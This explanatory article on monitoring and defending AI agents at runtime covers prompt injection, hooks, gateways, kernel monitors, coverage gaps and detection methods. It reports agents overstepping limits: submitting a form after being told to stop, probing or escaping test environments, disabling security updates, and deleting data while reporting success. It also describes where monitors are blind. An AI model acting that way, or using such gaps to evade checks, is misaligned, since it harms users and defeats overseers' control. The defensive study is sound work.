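# Monitoring and defending AI agents while they run: alerts, audit trails and automated response

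## What does it mean to monitor and defend an AI agent while it runs?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that another program offers, such as one that sends an email or queries a database, and a request to run it is a tool call. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, files, source code and payment systems, so a bad choice by the model can move money or leak a document. Runtime monitoring means observing and judging an agent's behaviour while it is in use, rather than testing it beforehand. Defending the agent also means acting on what the monitoring finds, by stopping an action, disconnecting the agent or repairing damage it has already done.

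In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They found that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring were still at an early stage. They count any measurement of a system as monitoring once the system is in at least partial working use. Security is one of their six categories; others include whether the system still works as intended and whether it complies with the law.

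### One turn of an agent's loop

Microsoft has published a simple example of a finance agent built in Copilot Studio, its product for making agents. The agent starts whenever an email arrives in an invoice mailbox. It uses one tool to create or update a record in the customer database with the payment details, and another to send the sender a confirmation. It can also search a finance policy file to answer questions about payment terms and refunds. Its instructions limit it to invoice data and basic finance questions.

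The agent then follows a pattern common to most agents, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the new input, here the supplier's email. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, say to create a record with this supplier's name and an amount of €3,200. The model only produces text, so the program runs the call, adds the tool's response to the prompt and queries the model again. On the second pass the model might request the confirmation email, and on the third, with nothing left to do, it returns a final message and the turn ends.

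Some designs begin with a separate planning step. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a pipeline that plans, selects a tool, executes, updates the state and repeats. In other designs, the model writes the plan as part of the text it generates before each request. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) traces the pattern to ReAct, an early framework that alternated thoughts, actions and observations.

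The invoice job takes two tool calls, but according to Bolin a single turn can take hundreds. The tools may come from several suppliers. Many agents get theirs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an outside program, called an MCP server, offer tools and data to an agent. Bolin notes that such a server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. What an agent can do may therefore have changed since somebody approved it. The coding agent's sandbox, which limits the files and networks its commands can reach, does not cover MCP tools, so they have to enforce their own limits.

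The loop is useful to a defender because the model requests an action and a program then executes it, so another program can inspect the request before anything happens. Dehghantanha argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted code generator and validate its output before anything runs.

### Harm with every permission in order

In Microsoft's scenario, an outsider sends the mailbox a message that looks like an invoice but contains hidden text telling the agent to search for unrelated sensitive information and email it to the sender. The agent can mistake this for a valid request and add both steps to its plan. It has permission to search its files and send email, so neither step breaks a rule.

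This is prompt injection, text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack is direct when the attacker types the text to the agent, as a visitor to a public chatbot can. In an indirect attack, the attacker puts the text in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a shared document or this email, and needs no access to the agent.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an old attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent this by passing the user's input in a form that the database can never execute. They can't enforce the same separation in a language model, because it receives instructions and data as one run of text from which it predicts the next fragment. Training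 and careful marking of outside content make prompt injection harder, but David C thinks it may never go away entirely. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the older term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf.

David C also passes on a rule from an exchange between two developers that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Applied strictly, the rule would take away the invoice agent's database tool, because strangers write most of the emails it reads. The agent could then no longer do its job, which is to update the database. Any agent that both reads outside text and acts on it remains somewhat exposed.

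An agent can make mistakes without an attacker's involvement. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, in Search Engine Journal, reports that in one test a model told to stop before the final submission of a web form submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. An invoice agent could similarly misread a total or update the wrong supplier's record.

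An agent may also reach its goal by means nobody approved, which researchers call specification gaming. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. In August 2026 the Directorate pointed to a real case where an assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

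The causes and remedies differ a good deal, but the behavior to be monitored is much the same each time. The agent calls a permitted tool in the normal way, and the result is harmful.

### What testing and access rules leave open

Companies test agents before release, which is useful. But testers mostly work in controlled settings, as Rao and colleagues point out, while real users and connected systems produce combinations nobody tried. The same input can also lead to different outputs on different runs, so an agent that passes a test once may fail it later. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

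*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company observed unwanted behaviour that its pre-release evaluations had missed. It paused access and turned the failures into new tests. This is OpenAI's account of its own model, but a company has little reason to invent failures in its own tests. Training a model to behave well is also not enough on its own. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic conceded this in October 2026 and called for layered safeguards and continuous monitoring.

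Access rules determine only whether an account may use a function on a resource. A rule that lets an invoice agent send email allows both a confirmation to a supplier and a message that leaks company secrets to a thief. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviews the agent's permissions once, at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert fires, and the logs look legitimate because everything happens under a trusted account.

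Checking permissions again at every call would deal with outdated approvals, but it would not catch a harmful request that the rules allow. OpenAI describes another problem with long-running agents, where each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

Tight permissions still limit the damage an agent can do. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber told ITPro for *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent with no means of deleting production data will not delete it, whatever its instructions. Monitoring has to deal with the harm an agent can do within its permissions.

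Academic research has so far paid little attention to what agents do while they run. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds concerned what goes into the model, chiefly prompt injection and related attacks. Only four (4.7 per cent) concerned the agent's actions, such as the misuse of tools. Studies of attacks outnumbered studies of defences by 3.9 to 1. The field moves quickly and the review doesn't cover work after 2025, but the shortage of research helps to explain why so much of the evidence on runtime defence comes from companies describing their own systems.

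### Recording, detecting, containing, repairing

The word "monitoring" often covers four separate jobs, and a company can do one of them well while neglecting the rest.

Recording produces an audit trail, a time-ordered record of each action, who or what took it, its inputs and its result. For the invoice agent, the trail contains the incoming email, each tool call with its arguments, and each response. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially the model's full input and output, and responding to failed calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. An agent can delete data and then report that the task went fine. Cragg advises keeping the log where the agent cannot alter it and never accepting the agent's summary as the record.

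Detecting means judging that something in those events is suspicious and raising an alert, a notice to the security team. Keeping a full log is not enough. Zack Korman, who runs the security firm Embroidery, said of a run of incidents in 2026 that "OpenAI had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". Korman sells security software and has an interest in making this point, but it is fair, because a company can buy log storage without getting a way to detect suspicious events.

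Containing an agent means limiting further harm by blocking, pausing or isolating it, or by removing its access. This requires control over the agent, which a system that only reads logs doesn't have. The Australian Signals Directorate's July 2026 advice accordingly lists mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent separately from live monitoring, alerts and logging.

Repairing deals with harm that has already happened. Suppose the invoice agent has written false bank details into forty records and emailed a confidential file to a stranger. Disabling its account undoes neither action. The company can roll the records back to an earlier saved state, but it can't recall the file. If a payment has gone out, the company needs to take a compensating action, such as recovering the money.

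### Before the action or after it

Detection can happen before or after an agent acts. An inline check must finish before the action runs, so it can block the action. After-the-fact detection analyses records of the action, so it can raise an alert but cannot prevent the action.

Before the summer of 2026, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations of its models in real time but mostly ran automated reviews over a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such reviews miss anything outside the sample and find problems only after they have happened. After several incidents, Anthropic added a classifier, a model that sorts events into categories, to watch for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

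Not every check should be inline, because each one delays every action it covers and a false alarm stops legitimate work. An inline check can also use only what has happened so far, while a later analysis can look at the whole session and compare it with events elsewhere in the company. Speed is also a practical barrier. OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of sessions of its internal coding agents after the fact, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that lower latency could eventually allow checks before actions.

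Some systems fall between the two kinds of detection. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows and can pause the session for the user to examine. The pause may come too late to stop the step that revealed the problem but in time to stop the next one. The two kinds of detection also work together. In Microsoft's invoice example, the check blocks the search, and the security team still receives an alert about the attempt.

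### The security team and its older tools

Those alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates and responds to them. Two kinds of software gather much of the data. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from many sources in one place, where analysts can search them and write rules that raise alerts. Extended detection and response (XDR) groups related alerts from devices, accounts, email and cloud services into incidents, so an analyst can see an attack as a whole. It usually also lets the analyst respond, for example by isolating a laptop.

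Both depend on knowing who did what, so an agent needs its own identity, meaning an account separate from that of the person it works for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and denying access to any agent not on a trusted register. Many agents are not set up this way. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, the agent opens documents with the signed-in user's identity, so a log that records only the account name would attribute the agent's actions to the user.

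Monitoring and defending AI agents draws on several older practices. Intrusion detection, which dates to the 1980s, searches network traffic and system logs for known attack patterns or departures from normal activity. Endpoint protection moved monitoring onto laptops and servers, where software can detect when individual programs start and can shut them down. Insider-risk programmes deal with employees who misuse their legitimate access, and they are probably the closest precedent, since a compromised agent can steal data while appearing to function normally. Korman argues against relying on a model's good behaviour alone, likening it to handling insider threats only by hiring nice people. Agent monitoring also draws on DevOps, which builds automated testing and monitoring into software delivery. Rao and colleagues date its rise to around 2008.

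Agents make these older methods harder to apply. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. Agents also act on delegated authority and sometimes pass tasks to sub-agents that the operator cannot see, so the account in the log may be several steps away from whoever wanted the action. Their decisions also depend on natural language. An intrusion detection rule can match a known piece of malicious code, but an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways, and the same prompt can produce different actions on different days. Lists of known attacks and profiles of normal behaviour are therefore both less effective for agents.

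How much this changes is open to dispute. Daniel Card, a security consultant whom ITPro also interviewed, regards agents as ordinary programs that generate code as they run, and holds that defenders can observe, detect and block everything a program does. That seems right for actions, since a database records an update in the same way whether a clerk or an agent made it. The reason for the update is harder to find, because it is in an email, a prompt and a few lines of model output that the database never receives.

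## Where can a monitor observe an agent, and how much does it see from there?

A monitor's position determines what information it gets and therefore what it can judge. When the invoice agent sends a supplier a confirmation, the model first generates the email as text, which becomes a tool call inside the agent program. It may then pass through a gateway before it leaves the machine as encrypted network traffic, which the operating system handles. A monitor can sit at any of these points.

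### Inside the agent

A filter on the model's input and output sits closest to the model. It is usually a classifier that reads both and can block either. Microsoft offers such filters, called guardrails, in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. For a model on its own, guardrails scan only the user's input and the final output. For an agent, they can also scan each tool call and its response, though this feature is still in preview. Someone with an owner's role has to set them up, and they apply only to agents built in Foundry's own agent service. An agent's guardrail fully replaces the one on its model, so a company has to check that the agent's guardrail covers everything it wants scanned.

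Microsoft acknowledges that classifiers often receive only isolated pieces of text. This input doesn't automatically show which tool is about to run or what the agent has already read.

A monitor can see more from a hook, which is a point where the agent program pauses and runs somebody else's code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has hooks for the start and end of a session, for each new prompt, and for the moments before and after nearly every tool call. The program passes the hook a description of the event and can wait for a decision. In one of Anthropic's examples, a short script checks the command the agent is about to run and blocks it because it would delete a whole folder. The agent then carries on without running the command. Users, project teams and company administrators can all install hooks through settings files. OpenAI gives developers similar checks around tool calls,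 as well as a way to pause a run until a person approves a sensitive step.

Each agent framework has its own hooks, so a company that uses four frameworks has to write the same rule four times. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is meant to fix this by defining eight standard checkpoints: before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, at the user's input, at the final output, at start-up and at shutdown. In Microsoft's worked example, a rule reads the arguments of an email tool and denies any recipient outside the company. (The invoice agent would need a subtler rule, because all its suppliers are outside the company.) The rule can take earlier tool calls into account only if the agent program passes them along.

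The orchestrator is the part of the agent that decides which step comes next. A check here can use the agent's stored history to compare a proposed step with the original goal and all earlier steps, and can block the step before it starts. Only the orchestrator's operator can add such a check or allow another product to add one, as Microsoft allows Defender to do for Copilot Studio agents.

### Between the agent and its tools

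A gateway is a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls and forwards them to the tools. It reads the name and arguments of each call in full, can block the call, and works with any framework. A platform team has to install it and make the agents connect through it. The open-source project agentgateway (2026) matches its checks to Microsoft's eight checkpoints and directly covers the four around model calls and tool calls.

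Network controls sit further out and filter all kinds of traffic. They can always read where a connection goes and how much data it carries, but they can read the content only if they decrypt it. For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft can apply the same web, file and threat filters that companies already use for staff. It also has a firewall in preview for traffic to remote MCP servers, described in *Configure Global Secure Access MCP firewall to secure Model Context Protocol traffic* (2026). An administrator must switch on the filtering for a group of environments, then create or update any custom connectors so their traffic takes the new route. Microsoft says policies currently apply to the whole organisation, so a company can't give one risky agent a stricter policy than the rest. Microsoft also lists several kinds of agent traffic that these controls don't support.

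### In the operating-system kernel

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. It makes each request with a system call. A monitor in the kernel can observe these requests whichever framework the agent uses, and it can follow any other programs the agent starts.

On Linux, the usual technology is eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which runs small programs inside the kernel without changing the kernel. According to the *eBPF Documentation*, each program attaches to a hook point, such as a system call or a network event, and runs when that event occurs. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel's verifier rejects a program before loading unless it can establish that the program runs a bounded number of steps and makes only valid memory accesses. The program can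 keep information between events in tables called maps, and it sends records to ordinary software for analysis. Loading a program requires special privileges, so the machine's administrator has to install it.

Many kernel monitors only observe, but some can block. In one test in *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), a tool checked a software patch as advertised but also deleted a system file. The tool call and its result both looked normal. One existing defence detected the deletion from kernel events and killed the program responsible, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer holds each system call until it has decided whether to allow it, and uses a language model to judge calls that its stored rules and earlier decisions do not cover. Across 340 attacks on coding agents, it cut the success rate from 99.4 to 10.6 per cent. It added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each harmless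 task. That delay is probably acceptable for an unattended coding job but would be long for an agent that answers customers.

| Position | What it can read | Can it block? | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model input and output filter | Prompts and generated text; in some products, tool calls | Yes | Developer or account owner |
| Hook in the agent program | Tool name, arguments, result and some session details | Yes | Developer, user or administrator |
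| Orchestrator | Goal, earlier steps and proposed next step | Yes | Whoever runs the agent platform |
| Gateway | Full content of the calls that pass through it | Yes | Platform team |
| Network | Destinations and volumes; content if decrypted | Yes | Network administrator |
| Kernel | Files, programs and connections on that machine | Some products can | Machine administrator |

### Actions without their meaning

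A kernel monitor observes nearly every action on its machine but reveals little about what those actions mean. The invoice agent's confirmation and an email that leaks a confidential file both appear as encrypted connections to the same mail service. A gateway can read the recipient and text of both emails, but only if the agent sends them through the gateway. If the customer database runs on another company's server, the kernel on the agent's machine never handles the update.

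For *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files that 64 software projects had written for coding agents. Only 607 (45 per cent) could become rules about operating-system events. The others required checking a file's contents or concerned matters such as how the agent explains its reasoning. Many of the 607 also depend on knowledge of the specific project. For example, a kernel monitor cannot enforce "run the tests before committing" until somebody specifies which command runs the tests.

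Several research systems try to attach the missing meaning to kernel events. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record system calls and to read the agent's exchanges with the model inside the encryption library, where the text is still readable. It links the two by checking whether the agent's own process started the program, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's response, and whether a file name or web address in the response reappears in the system call. A second language model then reviews the combined trace. In a test with a hidden instruction on a web page, the system reduced 521 events to 37 and the reviewing model identified the attack. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 2.9 per cent on average, but the evidence that it detects attacks comes only from case studies.

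Those clues fail when an unrelated program acts on the agent's work much later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling each exchange with the model and having the kernel monitor pass the label along. If the agent writes a file, the file carries the label, and so does any program that later opens it. In two case studies, AgentLoupe traced delayed actions back to the original exchange, adding 4.5 to 8 per cent to running time. Labels can spread too widely, however, and Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often AgentLoupe links unrelated events or misses real links. Agent-Warden uses similar labels for programs and files without reading the model's text. It added less running time, 0.2 to 3.5 per cent, but it cannot show what the agent was trying to do.

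The best measurement of the trade-off is in King, Zhang and colleagues' *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). They recorded 4,047 harmless and malicious agent sessions and gave ten detectors the kernel's system calls, the application's evidence (tool descriptions, prompts and transcript) or both. They scored each detector on how well it ranked malicious sessions above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For attacks that leaked data quietly through a log, application evidence scored 0.59 and kernel evidence 0.98. For attacks that only manipulated text the agent retrieved, application evidence scored 0.91 and kernel evidence 0.70. The combination scored highest on 11 of the 12 kinds of attack.

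Combining the two helped less with unfamiliar attacks. When King and colleagues tested the detectors on attack families missing from the training data, three of the ten did best on kernel evidence alone, including the strongest, which scored 0.92. But observing the kernel is not enough by itself. The default rules of Falco, a widely used kernel monitor designed for servers, scored about 0.57. Each session also ran in its own container, a sealed-off environment on the machine, so the researchers knew which kernel events belonged to which agent. That would be harder to know on a shared machine.

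### Coverage and its arithmetic

Coverage, the share of an agent's actions that a monitor inspects, limits what any detector can achieve. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of the bad actions it inspects but covers only 60 per cent of all actions. If bad actions are spread evenly, it catches 57 per cent of them (0.95 × 0.60). A detector that catches 99 per cent would raise the total only to about 59 per cent, whereas extending the original monitor's coverage to 80 per cent would raise it to 76 per cent.

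The calculation fails if bad actions are more common in some places than others. The catch rate then depends on the share of bad actions that the monitor inspects. If that share is only 20 per cent, the same monitor catches 19 per cent of bad actions, even though its overall coverage is still 60 per cent. An attacker who knows where the monitor is has a reason to act elsewhere. The calculation can also underestimate the catch rate. A company that puts its most dangerous tools behind the monitor may have 90 per cent of bad actions inspected, and would then catch about 86 per cent.

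In the ActPlane study, Zheng and colleagues replayed 114 rule violations by coding agents. Checks on prompts and tool calls detected 34 to 40 per cent of them, but almost none of those whose effect was hidden inside another program. ActPlane, which monitors from the kernel, detected 77 per cent. The researchers designed two thirds of the violations to be indirect, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday use.

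A coverage figure also depends on what counts as an action. Sessions in King and colleagues' data averaged about 3,500 kernel events, so a percentage of system calls is very different from a percentage of tool calls. Neither percentage accounts for severity, since deleting a database counts the same as reading a file.

Security engineers have long aimed for complete mediation, in which every access to a protected object must pass through an authorisation check. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Complete mediation is hard to achieve. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a tool-checking system built into a kernel, withdrew its earlier claim of 100 per cent mediation after its author measured the result.

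### The guardscope measurements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) set out to test such claims in *guardscope*. They first listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, grouped into nine families that range from a function running in the agent's own memory to calls to remote tools and work delegated to another agent. They drew up the list in discussion with two AI models, so it is a considered judgement, and others might divide the paths differently. They then defined eight control designs, including one with no control.

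The static stage examines a control's source code to determine what the control would have to intercept on each path and whether the code does so. It then labels each path checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain. Toyoda and colleagues also sorted dozens of existing systems into the eight designs, mostly from the systems' documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level control they found to test.

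The measured stage runs 15 prepared actions through a real agent program with the control in place. A script replays the actions without a language model, so every run is the same. Before the test, the control must refuse an action that its policy forbids, to prove that it is working. During the run, Tracee, an independent eBPF sensor, records kernel activity. The framework verifies the control's own log against Tracee's record. It classes each action as checked, bypassed or prevented, where "prevented" means that something other than the policy, such as a network block, stopped it. If the control reports a denial, the framework confirms that the action left no trace in the kernel.

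| Control design | Paths checked, by analysis (of 15) | Test actions checked, as measured (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | Remote tool calls only |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1, and 1 prevented | Remote tool calls only, and 2 prevented |
| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | 3, and 1 prevented | 7, and 2 prevented |
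| Agent program's own permission checks | 5 | 7 |
| Permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | 7 |
| Policy engine inside the agent program | 5 | 7 |
| Kernel-level control | 13 | 7 |

In the analysis, up to four more paths per design are conditional on how a company sets up its system. The test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the middle column is untested reasoning. "Checked" means only that the action reached the control, which may still allow it if its policy is bad.

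The most surprising result is for the kernel control, ActPlane. A control in that position could in principle check 13 paths, but ActPlane checked only seven of the 15 test actions, because a kernel control inspects only the events its developers have attached hooks to. The controls inside the agent program covered only the seven tool calls, while ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions. Either kind of control alone covers 47 per cent of this workload. Together they would cover 14 of the 15 actions, or 93 per cent, though Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together. Adding a gateway to the permission checks gave the defender more detail about the same calls but no extra coverage.

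A design's coverage in use depends on which paths the agent uses most, as well as how many the design checks. A design that checks one path in 15 could cover nearly everything done by an invoice agent that can only call a few remote tools, all behind one gateway. The same design would cover far less of the activity of a coding agent that can run any command. Giving an agent fewer tools therefore makes it easier to monitor as well as less dangerous.

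A company cannot always choose where to monitor its agents. If it runs coding agents on its own machines, it can combine hooks with a kernel monitor. But a company that builds its invoice agent in Copilot Studio has no access to the kernel of Microsoft's servers, so it can only use the positions Microsoft makes available.

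## How does a monitor decide that an action is suspicious?

A monitor can judge whether an action is suspicious in several ways. In the example of the invoice email with the hidden request for sensitive files, a classifier could recognise the hidden text as an instruction when the agent reads the email. A rule could forbid the agent from sending attachments outside the company. A statistical model could detect that this agent has never searched for such files before, and a second language model could compare the search with the agent's task and find no connection. These four methods use different evidence and fail in different cases.

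### Reading text for hidden instructions

To build a prompt injection classifier, developers collect examples of attacks and of ordinary text, label them, and train a model to tell them apart. The model is usually much smaller than the agent's own. The monitor passes each new prompt, document or tool response to the classifier, which returns a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor blocks the text or raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent messages that resemble them, such as a supplier writing "please ignore my previous invoice and pay this one instead".

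PromptGuard 2 is a classifier of this kind. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes it as one layer of LlamaFirewall, which Meta runs in production. Another layer checks the agent's written reasoning for goals the user did not set, and a third scans generated code for security flaws. LlamaFirewall cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, by 90 per cent, to 1.75 per cent. That figure is for the whole system, so the classifier's own contribution is unclear.

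A classifier relies on wording, which an attacker can change. It also misses cases where an agent goes wrong without reading any malicious text, as when one disabled security updates to maximise uptime.

### Rules about actions and their order

An explicit rule tests the action rather than the wording. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules for agents, in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. One example rule triggers before any bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so prompts the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or make the agent's model reconsider.

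Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec's rules on a coding agent with 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In 58 of the 89 unflagged cases, the agent had not written the fault it was asked for. Excluding those cases, the rules flagged about 91 per cent of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, about one in six. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the test contained, so 91 per cent is a generous estimate. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a tenth of the cases, they flagged 87 per cent of the risky code in the remaining cases.

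Many policies concern the order of actions, so the monitor has to remember earlier steps. Take the rule "no deletion without a fresh approval", where fresh means at most six steps old. A small state machine can enforce it. The monitor adds one to the approval's age at every step, then looks up what to do:

| Current state | Event | Decision | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fresh approval | Agent requests a deletion | Block | No fresh approval |
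| No fresh approval | Approver confirms | None needed | Fresh approval, age 0 |
| Fresh approval | Agent requests a deletion | Allow | Fresh approval |
| Fresh approval | Approver confirms again | None needed | Fresh approval, age 0 |
| Fresh approval | Age passes six | None needed | No fresh approval |

The monitor would allow a deletion five steps after the approval and block one seven steps after it. If each approval should cover only one deletion, the third row would return the monitor to "no fresh approval".

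The six-step limit comes from Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, who applied it to an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident. That agent also needed a saved checkpoint no more than three steps old. Ferrando points out several ways in which such a rule can fail:

- If the monitor discards routine events to save work, its step count runs slow and an old approval looks fresh.
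- If it drops the incident number, an approval for one incident authorises a repair or report for another. In a test, this let through one of six unsafe requests.
- If it treats the agent's statement that somebody approved the action as evidence, the rule is worthless.
- If a blocked request puts the machine into a permanent state of violation, it will refuse every later request, including valid ones. The check should judge only the current request, while the log keeps the failed attempt.

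A rule also depends on the facts it receives. Ferrando tested two monitors on 34 scripted tool decisions, six of them unsafe. One monitor checked the order of actions, and the other checked the content and destination of reports. Each alone let through a different two of the unsafe requests, but together they stopped all six and blocked no safe ones. No live model chose the actions, so the result shows that the two monitors can work together but not how often either would succeed in practice.

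*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which also consults the state of the database. One of its rules lets a shop's customer service agent read an order only if the agent has already successfully looked up the customer by email and that customer owns the order. Agent-C keeps a trace of all calls so far and translates the rule into a logical formula. A solver, a program that works out whether such a formula can be true, then tests whether the proposed call would break the rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate the call again and steers it away from the rejected version.

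In tests on simulated retail and airline customer service, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks. A perfect score means that the agent obeyed the rules as written, and writing them is hard. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated plain-language tasks into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1 per cent of the time but had the intended meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably do better. A mistranslated rule is worse than an obvious error, because the monitor will report full compliance with the wrong policy.

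Most rules react only when the agent proposes the forbidden step. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) is designed to intervene earlier. An expert defines the unsafe states and the facts that matter, such as whether a household robot is in the kitchen and whether the stove is on. The system then counts how often recorded runs moved from each state to each other state. In one example, the stove came on in 31 of 184 moves from "in the kitchen, stove off", a probability of 16.8 per cent. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. For instance, if the threshold is 0.9 and the calculated probability is 0.86, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

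In household tasks, these warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent still completed 80 per cent as many tasks as before. Halting the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator. At the loosest threshold, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation, depending on the scenario. The driving software was not a language model agent, so those times are weak evidence of how early warnings would come in office work.

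### Departures from normal behaviour

In anomaly detection, the monitor learns from recordings of normal runs and scores each new step by how much it differs from them, so it needs no list of attacks or forbidden actions. An invoice agent that suddenly searches personnel files should get a high score even if nobody thought to forbid that.

A threshold on single steps will miss a run that is only slightly odd at each step. A standard remedy from the 1950s is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up the excess:

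S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the anomaly score at step t, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total S_t starts at zero and can never fall below it, so a long quiet period does not build up credit that would hide later trouble. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, five scores might give:

| Step | Score x_t | Calculation | Total S_t |
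|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 + 2.1 − 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.0 + 2.3 − 0.5 | 4.8, alarm |

No single score comes near 4, but three raised scores in a row set off the alarm. A higher h would give fewer false alarms but later warnings.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied this method to 2,823 recorded agent runs, using three agent frameworks and four models. In the basic version, 43 numbers describe each step, covering the meaning of the output, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details such as the tool used and the time taken. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step's numbers, and the size of its error is the anomaly score. The monitor keeps a separate CUSUM for each kind of information and bases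 its alarm on the highest one, because an average could hide a change in one of them.

Detection varied widely by type of failure. Across nine collections of runs, the monitor caught 48 to 100 per cent of loops, in which the agent repeats itself, but at most 20 per cent of cases where the agent received the wrong document. Adding measurements of the content of tool responses raised detection of corrupted content from 28 to 59 per cent overall. Dubey introduced most of these failures deliberately. On 11 failures that arose on their own, the monitor did no better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones.

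Dubey compared the network with several baselines, including the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a single step lies from the distribution of normal steps without taking earlier steps into account. The network beat this baseline by 9 percentage points when the run lasted no more than three steps after the fault began, and by 40 points when it lasted nine or more. A rival neural network did better than Dubey's once it had the same CUSUM arrangement, so accumulating evidence across steps seems to matter more than the choice of network.

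False alarms are the method's main weakness. Dubey set the alarm limit so that about 5 per cent of healthy runs would trigger an alarm, but in one later comparison the monitor flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17 per cent) while catching 54 per cent of failures. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another, it flagged 75 per cent of healthy runs, but it worked well again after recalibration on the second model. A company would therefore have to record new healthy runs whenever it changed the model, and perhaps when it changed the tools.

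There is little evidence on lead time. The monitor had a mean lead of 4.6 steps on simulated data, which Dubey built to contain recognisable signs of each failure. Real runs may allow less warning. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61 per cent ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught only 4.8 per cent of the failures at the 5 per cent setting.

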